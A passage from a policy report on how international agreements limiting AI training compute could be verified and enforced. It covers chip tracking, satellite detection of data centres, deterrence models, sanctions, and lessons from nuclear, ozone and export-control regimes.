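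A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) might avoid some of that expense. In one version, a separate secure processor sits beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can be slower and simpler than the AI chip, which makes it easier to secure. Technicians could also add it to existing servers.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. Each should eventually be able to expose a violation on its own, so a state would have to evade all six to hide one.

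| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record and certify their own work | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices compare data moving between chips with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total work, and trusted chips re-run samples | The estimates are imprecise |
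| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | A state may choose loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States collect their own evidence | Other states can't easily check it |

The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%, compared with 26% for a group of 30. The real chance could be lower, since colleagues on a secret project influence one another. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be in a position to report violations.

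### How soon the methods could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design each method and put it into use. Their ratings include:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Physical chip count | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Monitored gates and perimeters | High | Under 2 years |
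| Comparison of power use with recordings of permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by reply time | High | 2–4 years |
| Accounting for chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates and assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments have not made an effort on that scale, so even the quicker methods may not be ready two years after publication.

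### What has been tried

Inspectors have decades of experience with nuclear sites, but no international AI agreement yet gives inspectors the right to enter data centres. The closest existing practice is in export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established, along with comparing a customer's declared use of chips with its line of business. It classes audits of the capacity cloud companies provide to customers as new. The paper proposes using export enforcement to test methods for later AI agreements. This would provide useful experience, but a company that needs American chips has much more reason to accept checks than a rival power does.

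The UK government's AI Security Institute piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. They used Confidential Computing to run safety tests without exposing either side's information. All the participants cooperated, so the pilot didn't show whether the method would withstand a state that wanted to cheat.

Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work. If these checks leave doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch the chips off, because inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a chip has no power. A shutdown would cost the owner of a 100 MW site about $46 million a week at the Carnegie model's starting rents, so operators would have a strong reason to help develop better checks.

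## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can test or switch off only the chips they know about. A state that wanted to break a training limit could declare most of its data centres and carry out the forbidden run in one it had left off the list. Other states would have to find that data centre or establish that the first state had too few spare chips to fill it.

*The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper (Barnett, 2026), points out that even an honest state has to convince its rivals that it has no hidden chips, including on military sites they are not allowed to enter.

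### What reveals a data centre from outside

Epoch AI has shown that outsiders can identify data centres without government powers. Its researchers begin with news, company announcements and social media posts, then study satellite images and permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In one case the researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so they looked for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

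Researchers can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design is a more serious problem because it has no obvious fans outside, even though one data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

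Permits and electricity records can help to find undeclared data centres. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre that has them normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often gives their number and size. Electricity records help because a data centre's demand hardly falls at night, unlike an office's. However, smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock.

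Scher and colleagues propose adding several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors. Each government would compare its complete records with the declared sites, and foreign inspectors would check samples. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment needed to build and run data centres.

| Method | What it can reveal | Whose cooperation it needs |
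|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling units, generators, heat | Nobody's |
| Aircraft and drones | The same features in more detail | The host country, which controls its airspace |
| Electricity records | A large, nearly constant load | The utility |
| Permits | Planned buildings, generators and turbines | Local authorities |
| Sales and customs records | Chips missing from the declarations | Chipmakers, distributors and customs offices |
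| Ground sensors | Vibration and noise from cooling equipment | Usually the host country, because the sensors must be near the site |
| Whistleblowers | Where a secret site is and what it does | Employees who can report safely |

A state with a secret data centre would probably refuse overflights and withhold its utilities' records. Satellites can collect images of its territory without its cooperation. The IAEA already routinely uses satellite images to check states' declarations about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Chip sales records are also hard for the state to withhold, because the chipmaker is usually in another country.

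Using several independent methods makes an undeclared data centre more likely to be found. If satellite images had a 60% chance of revealing a site and sales records had a 50% chance, there would be an 80% chance that at least one of them would reveal it.

### Three parts of enforcement

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks for governments: stopping declared data centres from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to declared data centres, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They then ask how each task changes as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls.

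Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain manageable because each has a last resort. Inspectors who can't tell what a declared chip is doing can have it switched off, and governments that lose track of new chips can halt production at the few factories that make them. The paper considers only whether these drastic steps are technically possible, and law, commerce or sovereignty might prevent them.

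Monitors have no last resort for finding hidden data centres. Smaller sites are harder to find because they have fewer distinctive features and resemble more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection of hidden sites to fail first as the threshold falls. If it does, monitors will see only the compute that states disclose.

### How detection weakens with size

The table summarises the findings for sites that nobody has tried to hide.

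| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site with extensive cooling | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

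A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a row of cooling towers but a building of only about 2,000 square metres. That combination would be unusual in the United States, where 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need the towers. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as a site with 100.

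Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They say concealment needs more research and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public studies don't reflect.

### How strong the evidence is

The 10 MW figure depends heavily on one test, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and the sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW. The test therefore shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but not that it is impossible below that.

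They don't report how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. False alarms would matter a lot in a search of a whole country. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a scan of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

The number of known data centres also rises steeply as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, made with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. That range is probably too low, because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Pilz and Heim put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. If a team of inspectors could check one site a week for 50 weeks a year, checking 1,325 sites in a year would take 27 teams, and checking 30,000 would take 600.

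Sales data cover more of the world's chips than satellite searches do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners combined.

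Knowing who owns AI chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and that its figures for China exclude smuggled chips. If the smuggled chips are mostly counted in the group of other owners, Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 would make up about a fifth of that group's chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A single cluster of that size would need about a gigawatt and would be very hard to miss, but the same chips could fill a hundred sites with 10,000 each.

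Epoch AI has located far fewer chips than it has traced to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure of 15% for the share in known data centres. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate to 46% of world AI compute as of 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). The rest isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. It warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Its *Data Centers* covers only 96 sites, the largest of which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A government with access to customs files and company records could presumably locate many more sites.

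### What a hidden site could train

The size of the smallest site that governments can find determines which training limits they can enforce by searching. The time a site needs to reach a limit is:

time = training limit / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Working with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days:

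10^24 / (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds

The same calculation gives the other times:

| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |

Suppose governments can find every site with at least 10,000 H100s but none that are smaller. A hidden site just below that size could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in four years, by which time its chips would be outdated. That is less than 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the proposed treaties, but the site could exceed a limit of 10^26 in ten months and one of 10^25 in a month. This kind of enforcement would fall far short of upholding the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, since 1,000 H100s could exceed it in a month and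 would draw less power than the largest site that Clymer's program missed.

Even the ban at 10^27 has little margin. According to Epoch AI, most leading training runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. At the same utilisation, the hidden site would reach 10^27 in about four years instead of eight. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s would take about five months.

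A low threshold therefore depends on records of where the chips went. The American limit on remote access, about 760 H100s, is also below the size that satellites can reliably find, but officials can enforce it through the operators of known data centres.

### Why detection is getting harder

On-site power can make a data centre harder to find, because a site with its own gas turbines may not appear in a utility's records. Such sites are becoming common enough in the United States that a missing grid connection is no longer suspicious. However, turbines are visible from above and often need permits. Epoch AI used satellite images of turbines as one of its sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene.

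Better algorithms make smaller sites more dangerous. MIRI estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is at the low end of the range Barnett cites, with 60-fold at the high end. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or in just over one year at the 60-fold rate. A month-long run that now needs 100,000 H100s would then need 1,000.

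A state could hide a training run more easily by spreading it over many small sites, because each site could be too small for satellites to detect. Spreading the run over several large data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, doesn't help hide it.

Decentralised training runs over the internet have so far been small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the leading models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. Epoch AI thinks they probably won't catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers will struggle to gather enough chips. Training also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. A simple extrapolation suggests that a run over 10,000 sites would need six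 times as much compute for the same result.

This offers limited reassurance for a treaty, because leading models keep growing while a treaty limit may stay fixed. If distributed runs grew 20-fold a year from today's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, they would pass 10^24 in about two months and 10^27 in two and a half years. Epoch AI's comparisons with volunteer computing and Bitcoin suggest that distributed training networks could eventually support runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than today's, or roughly 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Spreading a run over many sites could therefore undermine a low limit very soon and a high one within a few years.

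The existing projects operate openly, and a secret project would be much harder to run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that a secret project would need tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one. Someone would probably discover at least one site, but inspectors would still have to connect it to the others. MIRI has tightened its draft treaty to require more small clusters to register, but it relies mainly on whistleblowers, inspections and an early count of existing chips.

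### Why it helps more to track new chips

Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find chips that companies have already sold. New chips come from a few factories, so monitors can record each one before it leaves. Old chips may have changed hands several times, and smuggled ones may have no formal records. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments tracked all new production, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. A hidden site couldn't replace its chips, so its capacity would shrink as they failed.

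Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate. A chip registry works the same way whether 10,000 chips are in one building or spread across a hundred. Searching would still be useful as a check on the registry.

The initial count would have to be very accurate. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If China has 10% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be about 30,000. Running together at 40% utilisation, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three months and 10^27 in 2.6 years. For the United States, with 72% of the total, the missing share would be about 218,000, enough to reach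 10^27 in four and a half months. China would probably point out in negotiations that the same percentage error leaves the United States with a much larger reserve.

The 98.5% estimate may well be too optimistic. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its team remains substantially uncertain about covert projects and had different intuitions about them. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance and might refuse to include those held in military data centres.

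Delay makes the initial count harder, because governments may later have to find every chip sold before tracking begins. If 1% of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 went missing, they could fill two sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

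## Responding to violations and keeping countries in an agreement

Suppose satellite images and sales records reveal an undeclared site with 10,000 H100s, and its government says the site is for weather forecasting. Somebody then has to decide whether the site breaks the agreement. If it does, other governments have to make the state worse off than if it had complied. Most research on AI agreements stops before this point. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their study of verification, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave out penalties.

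### Who decides that a state has cheated

The MIRI draft treaty has the most complete procedure. If its Executive Council orders an inspection, the accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no state faces more than 20 such inspections a year. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

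The Council could act against Brazil or France, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. No state has such a veto at the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, where a 35-member Board of Governors decides by simple majority whether a state has breached its nuclear safeguards. The accused state has at most one vote.

The standard of proof matters as much as the vote. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a state's refusal to let inspectors in as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or as an offence in itself. The second option is easier to apply because nobody has to prove what happened inside the building. The MIRI draft goes further for declared sites by requiring the operator to switch off any chips that monitors can't check, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

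A low standard of proof catches many innocent operators. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sites break the rules, and that a test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites. It flags 18 guilty sites and 49 innocent ones, so only 27% of the flagged sites broke the rules. A flag is enough to justify a closer look or a short shutdown, but far too little to justify an air strike. An agreement therefore needs several standards of proof, with stronger evidence required for irreversible measures.

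### What other states can do

| Measure | Who can impose it | How fast it works | Cost to those who impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend access to shared capacity | The body that runs the site | Hours | Lost fees, and a weaker reason for the state to stay |
| Withhold new chips | Governments along the chip supply chain | Months to years | Lost sales, and more demand for rival chips |
| End software support | The chipmaker, or its government by order | Months | Lost contracts and customers' trust |
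| Switch chips off remotely | Whoever controls the chips' licences | Minutes, if the chips allow it | Buyers may avoid such chips |
| Cut the power | The host government or the operator | Minutes | Lost revenue and harm to other users |
| Impose trade sanctions | Any government, or the UN Security Council for all members | Months to years | Lost trade on both sides |
| Attack the site | Any state with the means | Hours to days after the decision | Deaths and possibly war |

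The fastest measures work best against companies. A government can cut off a disobedient operator within minutes, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that power to all the chips in one facility can be cut from a single point. But a government that is breaking the agreement won't disconnect its own data centre. Other states can only shut off what it uses abroad, unless they can disable its chips remotely. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include remote kill switches.

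Withholding new chips from a state that breaks an agreement works slowly because the state keeps the chips it already has. If world compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a state with 10% of the total and no new chips would have less than 4% after one year and about 1.5% after two. This would be a severe loss for a country that wanted to keep up, but it wouldn't stop a training run that needed only a month. The penalty would also be weaker under a treaty that capped chip production, because the rest of the world would pull ahead more slowly.

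Refusing to sell costs suppliers little during a shortage, but in a glut they could lose roughly $28 billion in computing equipment sales for a one-gigawatt site. Ending software support costs them less but also has less effect at first, because installed software keeps running without updates.

Some penalties take effect without a new decision, as when a chip stops working because its licence has expired. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such penalties to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before paying workers. Fines and seizures are more like collecting unpaid tax later.

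Force is the most contested measure. Under the MIRI draft, a state that has credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence may sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the site. The state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. It must announce what it is attacking and when it will stop, and may not take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

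The draft's safeguards are weakest on the use of force. An inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, but a state can launch an attack on its own judgement, and the Council reviews it only afterwards. The United States or China could then block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Scher and colleagues respond that states already use force for their security regardless of treaties, and that written limits make abuse less likely. That may be true of smaller powers, but it is hard to believe that a nuclear-armed state would treat the bombing of its data centres as lawful enforcement just because it had signed a promise not to retaliate.

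### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a state that weighs costs and benefits if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from cheating:

p × P > G

Here p is the probability of detection, P is the penalty and G is the gain. At a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than twice the gain, so the penalty for a violation worth $10 billion must be more than $20 billion. At a 10% chance, the penalty for the same violation must be more than $100 billion.

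This assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even when caught. If the response also takes the gain away, the condition becomes:

p × P > (1 − p) × G

At 50%, any penalty larger than the gain is then enough. Governments can seize chips but can't be sure of deleting every copy of a model, so the stricter first condition is safer for finished training runs.

Delay makes deterrence harder. Suppose that monitors are equally likely to find a hidden project in any month, and have a 50% chance of finding it within a year. After that year, the cheat has such a strong lead that nobody can punish it. If governments need several months to agree on a response, only early discoveries count:

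| Time needed to respond | Chance of a response within the year | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2 times the gain |
| 3 months | 41% | 2.5 times |
| 6 months | 29% | 3.4 times |
| 9 months | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 12 months | 0% | No penalty is large enough |

A decisive first-mover advantage undermines deterrence in two ways. Other countries must respond before the violator secures the advantage, and the violator stands to gain enormously. A state that expects to dominate its rivals permanently may accept almost any risk of sanctions. Ordinary penalties have a much better chance of working if advanced AI brings only a temporary commercial lead.

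### A pause that becomes harder to enforce

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled this problem for two countries that pause AI development, with one of them six months behind. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it gets ahead secretly without an answer. A secret advance doesn't pay if:

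3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

This gives p ≥ 0.32, so monitoring could deter a rational government even if 68% of secret advances would succeed. Few governments would find that reassuring, since a rival might misjudge its chances or care less about the risks.

In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats later can move faster. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitoring costs more as this time shrinks because monitors have to work faster. With Gan's figures, the two countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after about 19 months, or after 11 months if a response takes two months to organise. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months.

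Rivals that are closer in AI development have less time to react. If the second country had as much compute as the first but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries were exactly equal, one that cheated would be ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring would deter it if even a small lead was decisive.

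The payoffs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The model also leaves out sanctions, which would make cheating less attractive. Its more general result is that the time to respond can shrink even if the gap in capability between two countries stays the same. A cap on chip production should slow this decline, but it would also make a chip embargo less painful.

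### Whether the threat is believable

A threat deters only if the state making it would carry it out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes agreements in which secure chips prove compliance but don't block violations. Compliant states would retaliate against a violation by other means, probably including ending their own compliance, which would make the world more dangerous for them too.

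In Gan's model, a country's threat to join an AI race if its rival breaks the agreement can fail to deter the rival. In one version, based on the AI Futures Project's risk estimates, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather let its rival advance than join the race, so its threat isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research during the pause has made a race less deadly. The agreement is then sustainable for only about four months before monitoring becomes too expensive.

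*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same danger. It suggests that the prospect of conflict might be "enforcement enough" if leaders understood that a race threatened everyone. The paper contrasts this view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

The disagreement is mainly about what a government would gain by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs as supporters of a race see them. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and restraint while the other country races 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, and it produces the same prisoner's dilemma as competition over subsidies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this view understates the risks of accidents and war and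 overstates the benefits of winning. If racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, a government has no reason to cheat as long as it trusts its rival to keep the agreement.

That argument works only if every government able to build such a system accepts it. A treaty can't rely on shared fear of superintelligence alone, because a single government that doesn't share the fear could break the treaty. Scher and colleagues want force to be available against leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them.

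### Why states join and why they leave

Access to chips is the main benefit the proposals reserve for members. Under the MIRI draft treaty, members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders and also stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, three include export controls on AI chips, but only the MIRI draft mentions restricting outsiders' cloud access. Without that restriction, a country could stay out of the agreement and still use much of the members' computing power and AI models.

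Belfield expects members to have their own reasons for excluding outsiders, since they would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country whose lax rules attract AI companies. Readmitting such a country once it meets the standards also helps deter cheating, because a state that has permanently lost its chip supply has nothing more to lose.

The same leverage can drive states away. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. These countries can rely on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can restrict, degrade or cut off, or they can avoid those systems and fall behind. An agreement enforced by withholding chips increases this dependence, so the countries it is meant to keep in have more reason to develop their own supply. Fair procedures would help, such as notice before a cut-off, a right to appeal, and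 a ban on suppliers using the agreement to settle trade disputes.

A change of government can also end an agreement. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, under a new president, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Other governments will remember this when an American president offers them chips in return for decades of restraint.

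The MIRI draft makes leaving difficult. A state that withdraws must give up its large clusters during the year's notice, and others may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. But the government might keep its chips. If it expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice, it could use 100,000 H100s to reach even the loosest proposed training limit, 10^27 FLOP, in ten months.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to keep countries in an agreement, but leave these out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. Each measure would slow a country's exit or increase its losses from leaving, but would also create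 a target for hackers or a means of blackmail.

### Nuclear safeguards and the Security Council

The IAEA reports states that break their safeguards agreements to the UN Security Council, which can order all UN members to impose sanctions. Its record shows how slow this can be:

- **North Korea:** The IAEA reported it in 1993. The Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon.
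- **Iran:** Secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002. The IAEA's board found a breach in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.
- **Syria:** The IAEA reported it in 2011, four years after Israel had bombed the suspected reactor. The Council took no action.

The nuclear non-proliferation system has still achieved a lot. Very few of the states that accepted inspections have built nuclear weapons, and sanctions helped get Iran to agree to the 2015 deal. But sanctions did not end the dispute, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

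These delays would be too long for data centres. More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's sites and the first sanctions, which is about the working life of an AI chip. A state usually needs years to produce the material for a bomb, but a data centre in ordinary commercial use already contains everything needed for a forbidden training run. The United States and China could also each veto sanctions against themselves, because both are permanent members of the Security Council.

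The Iran nuclear deal had a procedure for restoring sanctions that is worth copying. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result. In an AI agreement, chip deliveries could stop after a complaint of a serious breach unless the members voted to continue them. This would tempt members to make false accusations, so a technical body should first confirm that the complaint has some basis.

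### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It banned members from trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got extra time and, from 1990, money from a special fund. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett, who argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country.

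The treaty also survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and later measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities tightened enforcement.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules would carry over fairly easily, since AI chips are also traded goods with few producers, but the rest of the comparison is much weaker. Industry found substitutes for most ozone-damaging chemicals at acceptable cost, while frontier AI has no substitute for large amounts of compute. Making CFCs illegally earns a factory some money, whereas secretly training an AI model could give a country power over its rivals. Foreign scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, but a secret training run leaves no such trace. The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from that of the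 fund and the substitutes, so an AI agreement that copied only the ban might attract far fewer members.

### Export control groups

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Exceptions to its embargo needed unanimous approval, so one member could block another's sale. Companies still evaded the embargo. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale became public only in 1987.

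CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members and leaves licensing decisions to each government. Changes to its shared list of controlled goods need consensus, which became much harder to reach after Russia, a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. So in 2024 the United States and several allies introduced matching controls on some chip and quantum technology outside the group. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also decides by consensus, but it showed the opposite weakness in 2008, when its members gave in to American pressure and exempted India from one of their main rules.

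AI chips should be easier to control than most goods on these lists. Belfield notes that each type of equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But even a handful of governments can be slow to coordinate. The United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, and matching Japanese and Dutch rules took effect nine and eleven months later. Export control groups also deal mainly with goods that cross a border and have little experience with remote access.

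### A small coalition or a universal body

Supporters of a small coalition base their case on the supply chain. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating compute in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Five or six governments could stop most deliveries of advanced chips, and they could agree on a response much faster than the Security Council. Belfield's chip agreement would work this way, probably without China.

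Such a coalition could put strong pressure on a country like Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. It would have much less hold over China, because the United States already denies China the most advanced chips and so can't threaten to withhold them. The coalition would instead have to offer to relax its controls in return for compliance, and China would have to believe the offer.

A universal body would leave fewer havens and would have a better claim to judge its members fairly. But it would respond more slowly because more states would have to agree, and a long delay can make even a severe penalty useless. Wide membership also costs money if poorer states expect chips or funds in return for joining, as they expected funds under the ozone treaty.

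Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches, with a council of only the United States and China but as many other members as possible. They estimated in 2025 that if the two countries stopped without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two therefore need other countries to join, even though the plan gives those countries little say.

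For enforcement alone, a small group that includes both the United States and China looks stronger than either alternative, provided that neither can veto a case against itself. Each could respond within days if the other cheated, and together they could put pressure on almost any other country. Other states could join later in return for chips and some protection against arbitrary cut-offs. The ozone treaty grew in a similar way, but it took 22 years to go from about two dozen signatories to every UN member.
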